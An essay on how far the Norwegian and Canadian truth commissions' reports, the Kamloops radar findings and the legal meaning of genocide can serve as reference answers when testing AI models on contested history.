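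Causes are harder still, because the people affected often have a firm view of why it happened. One commenter, in a collection by the Kven Association, says that many people take Norwegianization for a gigantic, well-meant language course, when its real purpose was to replace Kven identity with a Norwegian one for reasons of security. As evidence, the commenter points out that the state didn't apply the land-sale rules to the Forest Finns, who lived far from the sensitive border. Anyone can check this argument, but it isn't decisive, because the state claimed most of the land in Finnmark as its own and so had other reasons for special rules there. A tester should weigh the argument against that reply, as they should if a historian in Oslo had made it.

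## What the Norwegian commission's report can and cannot settle

In June 2017 the Norwegian parliament, Stortinget, voted by only 53 to 47 to have a mandate drafted for a truth commission. A year later it approved the mandate and appointed twelve members. Three were historians, and the others included a law professor, a social anthropologist and a retired bishop. The chair, Dagfinn Høybråten, ran Norwegian Church Aid, a relief organisation. Stortinget's committee report of November 2024 gives both 12 June and 14 June 2018 as the date of the appointment, so a tester who asks for the exact day should accept either.

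The commission, which delivered its report on 1 June 2023, had to describe state policy towards the minorities from about 1800, examine its effects today and propose measures for reconciliation. It did not take up individual cases, compensation or criminal liability, so the report can't settle whether a particular headmaster or boarding school broke the law.

### The apology of November 2024

When parliament debated the report on 12 November 2024, it expressed its "deepest regret" for the abuses of Norwegianization, apologised for the active part earlier parliaments played, and accepted responsibility for the consequences. The apology was the first of 17 resolutions. In others, parliament asked the government to plan a national centre for research on the policy, to get more children learning Sámi and Kven, and to consider making it easier for descendants to take back their families' original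 surnames.

The parties disagreed about how far reconciliation should go. According to Stein, Josefsen and Broderstad's *Majoritetsbefolkningen om fornorskning og forsoning*, a majority made up of Labour, the Conservatives and the Centre Party wanted reconciliation mainly through language and culture. Four smaller parties also wanted measures on Sámi rights to land and water. The right-wing Progress Party, which had opposed the commission from the start, voted against the apology. Its member on the committee, Carl I. Hagen, proposed abolishing the Sámi Parliament and withdrawing Norway from the International Labour Organization's convention on indigenous peoples.

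Norway's parliament did not endorse every sentence of the report. The committee majority wanted to address Norwegianization as a national policy with clear aims, and declined to go into individual stories or local differences. It also conceded that some parts of the history had received too little attention. An AI answer can state as fact that parliament apologised for the policy, but it can't cite the apology as support for a claim about one village.

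It is too early to judge the follow-up. The government must report on its work every year with the budget and give parliament a full account once each parliamentary term, the first in 2027. The Sámi Parliament asked for an independent body to check on the government, and a minority on the committee wanted to look into the idea, but none of the 17 resolutions provides for one.

### Existing research and 766 stories

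The mandate told the commission to base its account mainly on existing research and to fill gaps from archives and other sources. The report is therefore only as good as the research on each subject, which is uneven. The commission found more research on the North Sámi than on any other group, and much of it concerned the far north of the country. Historians had studied school and language policy in Finnmark and northern Troms closely, but nobody had systematically studied how it affected individuals, even there.

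A tester can therefore rely on the report more for what schools in Finnmark did than for what happened to the South Sámi or the Forest Finns. The field is also small, so some commissioners may have been summarising their own or their colleagues' work, which makes the report's agreement with the standard histories even weaker confirmation.

The commission did add some evidence. It ordered eight outside studies on subjects such as reindeer herders' legal rights and the researchers who had measured Sámi, Kvens and Forest Finns in the name of physical anthropology. It also ordered two archive searches, one on child welfare and one on Forest Finns in the nineteenth century. In 2020 parliament passed a special law to regulate the commission's access to restricted records, and bound everyone who worked for the commission to keep confidential information secret for 100 years. This secrecy protects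 the people in the files, but it will also make some findings hard for anyone else to check.

The commission also collected personal stories, which people wrote down, told at open meetings or gave in interviews. In some interviews people talked about their lives with little guidance, and in others the staff asked about a set subject, such as fishing or lost schooling. The commission printed highlighted quotations throughout the report to show how people had experienced Norwegianization. When it used a story as a source for the history itself, it applied the ordinary rules of source criticism. A highlighted quotation is therefore testimony, and a tester who copied it into an answer key as a finding would make the mistake Malan accused his South African colleagues of making.

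Because everyone who told a story had volunteered, the stories can show what kinds of things happened but not how common they were. The committee majority noticed during the public debate that some people's memories differed from the overall impression the report gives. Those people may well remember their own childhoods accurately, and the commission could still be right about the policy.

### A conclusion in the mandate

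Parliament also gave the commission part of the answer in advance. The mandate stated that the policy had had serious negative consequences for the groups' culture, language, identity and living conditions. It referred to the wounds the injustice had left, and the commission's official name included the word "injustice". The commission later cited serious negative consequences in the same four areas as a reason for calling the policy an injustice. Its general statement adds little to what parliament had already declared, so anyone who doubts these consequences would need to look at the research and archives behind the report.

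This isn't a serious problem, because the conclusion was an admission that the state had done harm, not one that suited the state. But the admission should count only once, even though parliament made it and the commission repeated it.

The mandate also left much open. Parliament asked about the ideology and aims behind the policy and warned the commission that motives might have differed between groups. The commissioners reported less certainty about the policy's present-day effects than the mandate's wording called for, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had only wanted to confirm what parliament believed.

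### Six statements from the report

Even a short summary of the report contains every type of statement, and the commission is more authoritative on some types than on others.

| Statement type | What the commission wrote | How far that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Kvens in Alta took a dispute over local resources to the king, who backed them and removed the district governor. | Largely, and archives could still confirm or refute it |
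| Estimate | Northern Norway had 177 witchcraft trials, 37 of them against Sámi. | As far as the surviving records are complete |
| Cause | Contempt for the minority languages led to their loss. | Partly, since other changes also contributed |
| Moral judgement | The Norwegian state committed injustice against all three groups. | It gives reasons, which readers can examine |
| Legal label | The Sámi are an indigenous people; Kvens and Forest Finns are national minorities. | Not at all, because the commission took this from the law |
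| Name of a group | “Kven” is the clearest general name for the group. | It explains a choice that not everyone accepts |

The report treats the Sámi's legal status as an indigenous people as a premise, not a finding. A tester should rely on the Norwegian constitution for that status, since parliament confirmed it in a constitutional decision in June 2023. Some people still reject it. Hagen attached to the committee's report an email from Jarl Hellesvik, who argued that Sámi organisations and sympathetic officials had lobbied for an international definition that would include the Sámi. He pointed out that in 1958 the government had said an earlier convention dealt with groups that did not exist in Norway. Even if he is right about the lobbying, it would only help explain how Norway came to recognise the Sámi as indigenous, and the law would still recognise them.

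### Norwegianization as policy and as process

A user who asks when Norwegianization ended could get two correct answers, because the commission used the word in two senses. As a policy, Norwegianization means deliberate measures by national, regional or local authorities to make the groups give up their languages and customs and adopt Norwegian ones. As a process, it covers anything that had this effect, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a family might stop speaking Kven after moving to a town where nobody else spoke it.

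Authorities could also bring about Norwegianization by doing nothing. The commission thought passivity explained much of the state's treatment of the Forest Finns, and of the Kvens after the Second World War. Officials gave the minority languages no support. Some may have been thinking about other goals, such as evening out living standards between regions, but the result could still be extensive Norwegianization.

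The two senses explain much of a political disagreement. At the hearing in April 2024, which Stortinget published in full, the Conservative Svein Harberg said people kept telling him Norwegianization was still going on, and he asked for concrete examples. Two participants gave examples that don't require anyone to want the Sámi to become Norwegian. Toril Bakken Kåven, of the party Nordkalottfolket, named the law on motor traffic in the countryside, which doesn't recognise berry picking and inland fishing as trades, so people who make their living from them can't get permission to drive to distant lakes. Runar Myrnes Balto of the Sámi Parliament mentioned municipalities that fail to provide the Sámi lessons they owe a child.

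Labour, the Conservatives and the Centre Party later rejected the claim that the policy of Norwegianization continues. But they and every other party except the Progress Party accepted that policies with other aims might still have a Norwegianizing effect. In comments printed in Stortinget's *Sannhets- og forsoningskommisjonen* (2024), the Ministry of Energy similarly admitted that wind and hydroelectric projects can conflict with Sámi interests but denied that they are part of a deliberate policy of Norwegianization.

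A good answer would tell the user that the deliberate policy has ended and that people disagree about how far present laws still have the same effect. A tester should also allow some leeway on when the active policy ended. Stein and colleagues' survey question puts the end in the 1960s, while parliament wrote in the mandate that the policy had continued intermittently until the late twentieth century.

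The distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply to causes. The deliberate policy partly coincided with the country's general modernisation, and a family that stopped speaking Sámi in 1950 may have had several reasons. The commission admitted that it often could not be certain whether a present-day problem came from the policy or from something else. It chose to read this part of its mandate less strictly than the wording required, and tried to show that a connection was likely. It dealt only briefly with the effect of people moving to towns.

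For example, many pupils drop out of school lessons in Finnish and Kven, and the commission seemed to attribute this to the long years of Norwegianization. The Ministry of Education objected in its comments that there were more practical causes, such as schools telling families little about the lessons and offering teachers little training. Both explanations may be true, since a state that had spent a century discouraging a language would probably be slow to train teachers in it. But the evidence doesn't support attributing the dropout rate to the old policy alone, and an AI answer that does so also omits the practical causes that schools could fix soon.

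### Why the commission called the policy an injustice

The mandate didn't define “injustice”, and the commission decided not to restrict it to particular kinds. It judged the policy an injustice while accepting that the authorities at the time often thought they were doing what was best for the groups. According to the committee report from Stortinget, the commission reached this judgment because the policy had serious negative consequences and the people who made it did not recognise the interests and needs of Sámi, Kvens and Forest Finns.

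Neither reason depends on bad intentions. The commission assumed that if you seriously harm people while disregarding their interests, you wrong them even if you mean well. It never stated this principle, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two reasons without it.

The disregard matters as much as the harm. Governments often do harm by mistake, for instance when they close a small school and the village empties, and most people wouldn't call every such mistake an injustice. A defender of the officials could reply that they did think about the children's interests, because they expected Norwegian to help the children find work, but deciding what is good for people is different from listening to what they say they need. In the 1820s, before the policy took shape, Forest Finns had demanded schools and churches with Finnish-speaking teachers and priests, so at least one of the groups had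 told the state what it wanted.

The parties in parliament also disagreed about motives. Labour, the Conservatives and the Centre Party wrote that the authorities had sometimes justified the measures by citing a wish to help, but that with today's knowledge and understanding the treatment could only be called abuse. Four other parties wrote almost the same sentence but left out the wish to help. Both versions refer to today's knowledge, which leaves open whether officials could have known better at the time.

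Hagen is the most useful critic for a tester because he does not dispute that the policy existed. He thought its aim was a good society with a common language, common values and common living conditions. He compared the policy to the way Norway now expects immigrants to learn Norwegian and follow Norwegian law. He acknowledged that some measures involved what the commission called an injustice, but argued that special rights for some citizens would be a new injustice to others.

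Hagen's comparison doesn't work very well. In the same passage, he wrote that immigrants may of course keep their own language and customs where these don't conflict with Norwegian law, although the state needn't pay for it. Norwegianization aimed to make people give up their languages, so it fails by his own standard. His objection to special rights is stronger, but it concerns what Norway should do now. Someone can agree with him about the Sámi Parliament and still think the old policy was unjust.

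When a user asks whether Norwegianization was unjust, a model can state the documented harm as fact and report that the commission and parliament both called the policy wrong. It should then give the commission's reasons, because the user can't assess the judgement without them. A person who accepts the facts may still reject the moral principle behind the judgement, and the commission had no special authority on moral principles.

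### Mistakes and objections

In March 2024 government ministries sent parliament a list of comments on the report, including several corrections, some of which are easy to check. The commission wrote that the government had approved an application to start mining quartz at Nasafjell in February 2016. According to the Ministry of Trade, the government approved a zoning plan that month, and the company, Elkem, had not applied for a licence to operate the mine. The commission also described final talks with Finland in 2017 about salmon fishing in the river Tana, but the Ministry of Climate and Environment noted that there were no talks that year and assumed the commission meant 2016.

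A tester who used the report as ground truth would mark a model wrong for getting these two points right. To avoid this, the tester has to keep a list of the report's known errors.

Other comments deserve more suspicion, because the ministries were defending themselves. The Ministry of Climate and Environment complained that the commission had left out a 2020 ruling in which a district court found that the state had properly consulted the Sámi Parliament and local rights holders during the Tana talks. The rights holders disagree with the ruling. The commission should have included it, but it doesn't prove that the consultation was good. The ministry also objected to the commission's statement that the rules demand a lot of documentation before owners get compensation for reindeer killed by predators. It replied that most of the animals it pays for have no documented cause of death, though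 a herder whose claim failed might describe the system differently.

The corrections are nearly all about recent policy, such as mining, salmon and reindeer. The ministries commented mainly on the chapters about present-day consequences and on the proposed measures, so their silence about the nineteenth century doesn't show that the older history is free of errors.

Eleven of the commission's twelve members stand behind the whole report, and the other added a separate statement. A tester should read that statement before describing any finding as the view of all twelve.

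The commission divided minority rights into language and culture, which all the groups share, and land and water, which concern only the Sámi as an indigenous people. Stein and colleagues, who work at the university in Tromsø that housed the commission's secretariat, argue that it did not go on to examine how differently the policy had therefore affected the Sámi and the national minorities. They also point out that it did not clarify Sámi land rights, although 69% of the people they surveyed in June 2023 at least somewhat agreed that it should. The report will therefore be of little help to a model asked who owns a stretch of land in Finnmark.

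### What the majority knows and thinks

Stein and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five rounds between June 2021 and November 2023, nearly all of them from the majority population. The respondents came from a standing panel of randomly recruited members, so the researchers could follow changes over time. The share who had heard of the commission rose to more than 60% when the report came out and fell to 50% within five months. In 2022, mainly people in the far north knew about the commission. By 2023 awareness had spread across the country, probably because national newspapers and television had covered the report.

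Knowledge of the policy itself is harder to measure. The panel doesn't allow questions that test what people know, because respondents tend to drop out when asked such questions. Stein and colleagues instead asked how well people thought others knew about the policy. About a third thought most people knew it well in the case of the Sámi, and fewer than a tenth thought so for the Kvens and Forest Finns. Stein and colleagues conclude that the majority knows too little, which is plausible, but the survey only shows what people assume others know.

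Still, the gap between the groups is useful to a tester. A Norwegian who asks a chatbot about the Kvens may have heard almost nothing about them, and would struggle to notice a mistake in the answer.

In November 2023, 77% of respondents called the commission's work important or very important, after reading one argument for investigating past injustice and another for leaving it in the past. Even Progress Party voters gave it an average of 2.6 on a scale where 2 meant "of little importance" and 3 meant "important". Fewer, 64%, thought the report would help to reconcile the state and the minorities at least to some extent, and only 12% expected it to help a lot. When the researchers described a dispute over electricity supply to a gas plant in the north, 78% thought the government's energy policy could hinder reconciliation. The description mentioned strong Sámi criticism of the policy, which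 may have raised the figure.

People who trusted politicians and parliament were more hopeful, and Stein and colleagues treat trust as the decisive factor. But trust, education, gender, age and ethnic background together explain only 11% of the variation in how much people expected the report to reconcile the minorities with the state.

None of these figures measures how many Norwegians think the policy was unjust. A person can support an investigation while undecided about the injustice, or think an investigation unnecessary because the injustice is obvious. It is therefore a mistake for a model to cite the survey as proof that most Norwegians condemn Norwegianization.

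### When neighbouring commissions differ

The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, and other Nordic countries have set up commissions of their own. Finland's Sámi commission reported in December 2025. Norway investigated all its groups together, while Sweden set up one commission for the Sámi and another for the Tornedalians, Kvens and Lantalaiset, three related minorities in the north.

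Reports from different countries can disagree because the countries did different things. According to Stortinget's summary, the Norwegian commission contrasted Norway's assimilation policy with the Swedish policy known as “a Lapp shall be a Lapp”. Sweden tried to keep reindeer-herding Sámi apart from everyone else, including other Sámi, partly to keep an overview of herding and partly to protect it, but it assimilated the Tornedalians and the Sámi who didn't herd reindeer. If a user asks whether the Nordic states tried to assimilate the Sámi, the model should answer country by country, because a plain “yes” is right for Norway but misleading for Swedish herders.

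Each commission's findings deserve the most weight when they concern its own state. The Norwegian commission could only investigate Norwegian authorities, so its account of Swedish policy is second-hand. A tester should prefer Swedish research and the Swedish commissions on that subject.

Answering by country isn't enough when a subject crosses the border. The Tana river forms part of the border between Norway and Finland, and the Norwegian commission described Finnish cabin owners as a new group with fishing rights there. According to the Norwegian environment ministry, Finnish authorities say that the cabin owners had long had such rights on the Finnish side, and that Finland's parliament had restricted them until a constitutional change around 2000. Finnish law determines whether these rights were new, so a Finnish statute would be better evidence than either Norwegian text. Similar questions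 are likely to arise about the Skolt Sámi, whose homeland lies in Norway, Finland and Russia. If two commissions gave different dates for the same event, the model should look for the document behind each date, and mention both dates only if the documents don't show which is right.

Agreement between the commissions also may not be independent confirmation. The Norwegian commission met its Finnish and Swedish counterparts and was able to share its outside studies with them. If a Finnish or Swedish report makes the same claim about the Skolt Sámi as the Norwegian one, both may have taken it from the same historian.

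## How the Canadian record has changed since the commission reported

Canada's truth commission finished in December 2015, more than seven years before Norway's, so researchers have had much longer to add to and criticize its work. The 2006 class action settlement that created the commission also limited what it could do.

### Powers the settlement withheld

A schedule to the settlement, the *Mandate for the Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, required the three commissioners to collect statements, hold public events, research the history of the schools and write a report. It gave them no power of subpoena and barred them from holding formal hearings or acting as a public inquiry. They could not find that a person had committed misconduct unless a court had already established it or the person had admitted it. Similar limits applied to naming people without their consent. If a former pupil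 accused someone who had not been convicted of the offence, staff had to take the statement in private and leave that person's name out of their records.

The report's silence about a particular teacher is therefore no evidence that the teacher behaved well.

The commission could not issue subpoenas and relied on a promise from the government and the churches to provide all relevant documents. The fourth volume of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Canada’s Residential Schools* (2015) describes how slowly the government kept that promise. The first large batch arrived in the autumn of 2011. The government kept withholding papers in the national archives until an Ontario court ruled in January 2013 that it had to compile them for the commission. Documents were still arriving when the commissioners wrote their report, and they had not been able to read them all. In 2009 they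 had also asked the government to pay for research into deaths at the schools, which they expected to cost more than $1.5 million, but it refused. They called their work on the deaths “far from complete”.

### Attendance, abuse and neglect

The usual figure for attendance, 150,000 children, has to be an estimate. The government counted pupils each year, so the same child appears in several counts, and it stopped publishing the counts after 1966. Passafiume (2026), in *Canadians mark fifth annual National Day for Truth and Reconciliation*, writes that all 150,000 “were forced to attend”. This is too strong for the decades before 1920, when attendance became compulsory. The blogger at Dead Wild Roses accepted a reader's point that officials did not seize every child from unwilling parents, but denied that this made the system ordinary schooling. A model can safely write that the law compelled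 attendance for much of the period.

The commission described emotional, physical and sexual abuse at schools across the country. It left individual accusations to the separate compensation process, whose records it could use only with the consent of the people concerned. Those records are now at risk of destruction, and Olsen (2026), in *‘There’s Still So Much Truth We Have Yet to Uncover’*, calls the effort to save them a race against the clock. A tester who wants a reference answer about abuse at one school may lose the best source.

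The commissioners found from the government's own files that it never set adequate standards for pupils' health and safety and never properly enforced the ones it had, largely because it wanted to keep costs down. In their view, this neglect led to “unnecessarily high death rates”. Officials' letters and regulations directly support this causal claim, so it is stronger than most claims of its kind.

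### Whose deaths the commission counted

The commission kept two registers of confirmed deaths, one for children whose names it knew and one for the rest. To be included, a child had to have been a registered pupil, a day-school pupil who lived in a residence, or an orphan or destitute child living at a residential school, and to have died during the term or within a year of leaving. The commission allowed the extra year because schools often sent dying children home or to hospital. A third register held reports that needed more investigation, which did not count towards the total.

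By November 2014, the commission's staff had found 3,201 deaths, 2,040 with a name and 1,161 without. Many of the unnamed deaths come from principals who reported only how many pupils had died that year. The same child could be on both the named and unnamed registers, which would make the total too high, but missing records, which would make it too low, probably matter more. The government stopped publishing principals' reports after 1915, had no formal policy on reporting deaths until 1935, and destroyed 200,000 Indian Affairs files between 1936 and 1944.

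Saying that 3,200 children died at the schools is slightly wrong, because the commission could place only 832 of the deaths at a school. Another 470 children died in hospitals or sanatoria, 418 at home and 90 elsewhere, and the place of death is unknown for 1,391. Nearly everyone uses the looser wording, so it would be harsh to fail a model for it, but a tester should not fail a model for the more careful wording either.

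About 78% of the deaths with a known year occurred before 1940. Tuberculosis contributed to almost half of the deaths with a known cause. Between 1941 and 1945, pupils died at 4.9 times the rate of Canadian children aged 5 to 14, and in the 1960s at about twice the rate. These ratios may be a little too high, because the deaths include children who had left in the past year and the enrolment figures don't. Unrecorded deaths would have the opposite effect.

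The volume also contradicts itself in places. Its summary puts the share of deaths without a recorded cause at 49%, while the statistics chapter gives 42.6%. The summary also puts the share of the dead who are unnamed at 32%, but the register totals give 36%. The statistics chapter reports 1,150 unnamed deaths before 1940, but its own table gives that number for the whole period up to 2000 and implies 1,106 for the years before 1940. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but a model judge could mark the same answer right or wrong depending on which page of the report it had as a reference.

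### From 3,201 to more than 4,000

The National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation (NCTR), which holds the commission's archive, has since gone through about 2.2 million records that the commission never examined, according to NCTR's *Missing Children and Unmarked Burials Initiative*. In 2019 the centre published a memorial register of 4,037 children.

More than half of the increase came from counting deaths that the commission had set aside, rather than from new discoveries. The University of Manitoba's *4,037 Indigenous children listed in Memorial Register* breaks the total down into 1,953 children whom the commission had identified, 1,242 whose deaths it knew of but whose names it didn't, 477 whose deaths needed more investigation and 365 whom the centre had added. The commission had left the deaths that needed investigation out of its 3,201.

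In September 2025, NCTR announced that it had verified 1,143 more names and updated the details of over 1,000 pupils. Some of the new names may belong to children whom the centre had already counted without knowing who they were, so adding them all to the old total, which would give more than 5,000 deaths, could count some children twice. In October 2025, Olaniyan still gave the centre's total as “over 4,000”.

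The register is also a memorial, so it is a different kind of list from the commission's. An opinion piece in the Western Standard complains that many of the people on it were not residential school pupils when they died, citing Helen Betty Osborne as an example. The centre's senior archivist, Jesse Boiteau, had explained that it adds many names “at the request of family members” of children who had attended a school. Including those names is reasonable for a memorial, but it makes the list less suitable for calculating a death rate.

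Some much higher numbers come from Murray Sinclair, the judge who chaired the commission. *New details about missing children in TRC final report* (Babych, 2015) reports that when the commission's report came out, he thought the true toll might be as high as 6,000. Indigenous Watchdog attributes to him the view that it could be five to ten times the recorded number, or roughly 16,000 to 32,000. Sinclair was reasoning from gaps in the records, which are good evidence that the real number is higher but don't show how much higher. The method Peru's statisticians used needs several separate lists of names, but more than a third of the deaths on the Canadian commission's registers have no name.

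| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,201 | Commission, 2014 data | Confirmed deaths of pupils, named or not, up to a year after leaving |
| 4,037 | NCTR, 2019 | The same, plus 477 cases under investigation and 365 additions |
| Up to 6,000 | Sinclair, 2015 | His estimate of all deaths, recorded or not |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | Sinclair's “five to 10 times”, multiplied out | A looser estimate of the same thing |

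Journalists mix up the death counts. In February 2026, a Canadian Press story published by Energeticcity.ca, *B.C. First Nation says there may never be ‘full consensus’*, attributed a count of at least 4,100 deaths to the 2015 report. That September, the same agency correctly gave the commission's figure as 3,200.

### What the radar found at Kamloops

None of these totals includes radar findings. Archaeologists at the University of Alberta warn against comparing the totals with those findings, because the register lists recorded deaths, while radar surveys find places that may be graves.

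Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses into the soil and records the echoes that return where the soil changes, such as where it is looser or wetter. Digging a grave mixes the soil layers, and the disturbance can show up many decades later. The radar doesn't normally detect bones. Roots, stones, pipes and old trenches can produce similar echoes, so specialists look at the size, depth and arrangement of the disturbances before calling any of them a probable burial, which only excavation can confirm.

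On 27 May 2021, Chief Rosanne Casimir of the Tk̓emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced that a radar survey had confirmed the remains of 215 children at the former Kamloops school, some as young as three. Newspapers around the world, including The New York Times, reported a mass grave. This was wrong even as an account of her announcement, because a mass grave is a single pit holding many bodies, and the survey had mapped separate spots in an orchard.

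That July, Sarah Beaulieu, the anthropologist who had done the survey, described the spots as probable burials and said that only excavation could confirm them. She also reduced the number to about 200 because earlier digging had disturbed part of the site.

By the time the nation published its next substantial update, on 17 February 2026, it had also used laser scanning and dogs trained to find human remains. It had ruled out some areas and found “signatures that resemble burials” in others, according to CFJC Today's *Tk’emlúps investigators narrow focus in search for potential gravesites* (2026), but it gave no new number. One rival explanation was that the radar had picked up clay tiles from an old sewage line. *Search for burial sites rules out some areas but not others* (Rothenburger, 2026) reports that the scans had excluded tiles and utility lines where the different methods agreed.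 That makes graves there more likely, though outsiders would need the data to check it.

The nation hasn't decided whether to excavate. More than 500 children from 38 Indigenous nations attended the school at its peak, so any remains would need DNA analysis before they could be returned to the right community. Some former pupils hope digging would help lay the dead to rest, while others don't want the site disturbed. The nation may keep the orchard as a sacred place, in which case we may never know whether it contains remains.

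Children died at the Kamloops school, and the commission cited records of at least 51 deaths between 1914 and 1963. The radar found disturbances in the orchard, and the nation's investigators think some of them look like graves. Nobody has publicly confirmed human remains there. It is not known how many of the disturbances are graves, whether they hold children, who the children were or how they died. If all 200 or so were pupils' graves, the count of known deaths would be about four times too low. That is possible, given how many files the government destroyed, but other people may be buried there, or many of the disturbances may not be graves.

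### Digging elsewhere

Excavation has sometimes found no graves. *First Nation set to dig under church for potential unmarked graves* (Searle, 2023) reported that a Manitoba First Nation planned to dig beneath a Catholic church where radar had found 14 anomalies. The dig that summer found no human remains. This result can't establish what lies in an orchard in another province, but it shows that a whole set of promising anomalies can turn out not to be graves.

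At other schools, the graves are beyond doubt. In 2001, river erosion in Alberta exposed the remains of pupils from the High River school, which had closed in 1922, and 34 bodies were exhumed and reburied. When the Battleford school in Saskatchewan closed in 1914, its principal told the government that 70 to 80 people, most of them former pupils, were buried in its cemetery. According to *Manitoba to protect burial site near former residential school* (McDowell, 2026), more than 50 former pupils are buried under a Manitoba campground that the province will acquire and protect.

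Written records can settle questions that radar can't. *Documents Shed Light on Deaths at an Alberta Residential School* (Hermiston, 2026) describes papers that record years of disease and deaths at the Sturgeon Lake school, where a search for graves is under way. *Unearthing the truth about residential schools* (Azizi Kashi, 2026) reports that Scott Hamilton, an archaeologist who works for a survivor-led organisation in Ontario, thinks search teams put too much faith in “gee-whiz science” after Kamloops. It would be hard to accuse him of denialism, and a model shouldn't lose marks for explaining the limits of radar.

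### One sentence in a course for lawyers

Lawyers in British Columbia have to take a course on Indigenous history from their regulator, the Law Society of British Columbia. The course text referred to the discovery at Kamloops of an unmarked burial site containing the bodies of 215 children. In 2024 two lawyers, James Heller and Mark Berry, proposed a resolution to describe it as a potential burial site instead. First Nations organisations condemned the proposal as denialism, and the society's members narrowly voted it down that September. Heller later sued the society for libel.

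In effect, the members were grading a sentence, and it fails as a description of what is in the ground. Nobody had confirmed that there were bodies, radar can't show that a body is a child's, and the surveyor had withdrawn the number 215 three years earlier. Heller and Berry's version was better on all these points, and their motives don't affect the grade.

A defender of the course could reply that the sentence only recorded what the nation announced in May 2021. Read that way, it was accurate, and adding "potential" would have made it less so, because the nation announced that it had found remains. Many recent accounts wrongly add this qualifier to the announcement. UBCIC's *Fifth Anniversary of Tk'emlúps te Secwépemc Announcement* (2026), a statement from an organisation of British Columbia chiefs, describes the 2021 news as preliminary findings of "over 200 potential burials". A model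 trained on such texts might tell a user that nobody ever claimed to have found remains. The course needed one sentence about the announcement and another about the evidence.

### What the sceptics get right

C.P. Champion and Tom Flanagan, a former adviser to Stephen Harper, edited the best-known sceptical book, *Grave Error* (2023). *Who’s Behind the Residential School Denialism Movement?* (Enns, 2026) describes the wider movement as a network of retired academics and think tanks that is “chipping away at established truths”.

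The sceptics have a strong case on Kamloops, because politicians and newspapers treated a radar survey as proof of bodies and were slow to correct themselves. They can also fairly complain about secrecy. Rothenburger, a former mayor of Kamloops, objected in *Vague reassurances about reconciliation aren't cutting it* that the 2026 update had very little detail for a five-year investigation. CIRNAC's *Access To Information Order* (2026) records that the federal department that funds such work released 607 pages about the project only after the Information Commissioner ordered it to. The department blamed a backlog and the need to consult the nation about confidentiality. Both explanations may be true, and there are good reasons for some privacy when investigating children's graves, but outsiders can't be expected to treat unpublished data as settled.

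Another good point is that the commission compared pupils' death rates with those of Canadian children in general, many of whom were much better off. A reader at Dead Wild Roses argued that disease was worse on the reserves than in the schools. If so, the schools might not explain the whole gap. The blogger asked for figures by period and region, which are needed to settle this. But even if the schools compared favourably with the reserves, the finding of neglect would stand, because the government had taken charge of these children and its own medical officer warned it about tuberculosis in 1907.

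The Western Standard piece also cites Nina Green, who examined death records for 30 of the 139 schools and concluded that almost all the children were buried on their home reserves. The commission found that for most of the schools' history the practice was not to send bodies home. Green may be right about the deaths she examined, but her result covers only children with a death record, and the families still searching are often looking for children without one.

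Doubts about Kamloops don't justify doubting everything else. The same reader was wrong to insist that there was no evidence anywhere of missing children. The commission's report mentions two boys who ran away from the Sioux Lookout school in Ontario in 1956. The principal waited a month before telling anyone, and nobody ever found the boys.

### What Canadians believe

Many Canadians agree that the schools amounted to cultural genocide but want further evidence, such as an excavation, before they accept that the Kamloops anomalies are graves. In a 2025 Angus Reid Institute survey, each view had majority support, and most Indigenous respondents also wanted further evidence about the anomalies.

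This is consistent, because the case against the schools never depended on Kamloops. A model also shouldn't treat a question about the graves as a sign of hostility, since most of the country wants to know whether anyone has found bodies. It should answer the question directly before giving any background on the harm the schools did.

### Writing the reference answer

Since 2015, researchers have added deaths to the record, but no new evidence has overturned the commission's core findings on compulsion, abuse or neglect. A tester should therefore accept a count of 3,200 deaths from a model that attributes it to the commission, and just over 4,000 from one that attributes it to the centre.

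The commission's report can't be used to judge answers about the Kamloops announcement, which came more than five years later. A test that checks only for contradictions with the commission would pass a model that falsely claimed searchers had dug up 215 bodies, since no finding rules that out. Adding later official reports wouldn't fix this. *Sites of Truth, Sites of Conscience* (2024), the final report of the special interlocutor on missing children, has the words “mass graves” in its full title, and a careless judge could take that as confirmation of mass graves at any site in the country.

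Kamloops therefore needs an entry of its own, which might read:

In May 2021 the Tk̓emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced that radar had found the remains of 215 children at the former Kamloops school. The nation now calls them potential burials, and the estimate has fallen to about 200. Records show that at least 51 pupils died there. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed human remains at the site, and the nation has not decided whether to excavate.

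The last sentence needs a date because a single excavation could make it false. A model judge still using the old entry would then mark down every model whose answer reflected the new finding.

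## Contested words for events and peoples

Canada's truth commission described the policy behind the residential schools as "cultural genocide". Seven years later, the House of Commons called what happened in the schools "genocide". A tester has to decide whether it is a mistake for a model to use one term instead of the other.

Copying an official report's wording doesn't guarantee accuracy, even on plain facts. *Yoorrook Truth Be Told* (2025), the final report of the Yoorrook Justice Commission, a truth commission in the Australian state of Victoria, states that the Aboriginal population fell by "more than ninety per cent from 15,000 to just 1,907" in twenty years. The fall between those two numbers is 87%, so a model that corrected the percentage would be more accurate than one that quoted it. A tester can't check the use of "genocide" with arithmetic, but needs to know the word's legal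 definition before judging who has used it well.

### Genocide in law

The Genocide Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948, lists five acts that can constitute genocide: killing members of a group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions meant to destroy the group physically, imposing measures to prevent births, and forcibly transferring the group's children to another group. Any one of these is enough, so genocide doesn't require killing. But whoever commits the act must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", in whole or in part.

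Most disputes are about intent. The neglect that Canada's commissioners blamed for pupils' deaths came largely from cost-cutting, which doesn't necessarily show that the government wanted a people to disappear. Better evidence of intent comes from Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Department of Indian Affairs and told a parliamentary committee in 1920 that he wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been absorbed into the body politic. Whether absorbing a people counts as destroying it depends on how "destroy" is defined.

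International courts have mostly taken "destroy" in the legal definition of genocide to mean physical or biological destruction. In 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that attacking a group's culture isn't genocide on its own, although such attacks can be evidence of intent. Mohamed Shahabuddeen, one of its appeal judges, disagreed three years later, arguing that the intent could also be to destroy a group as a social unit. The International Court of Justice said in 2015 that taking children away can destroy a group physically, because the group may be unable to renew itself.

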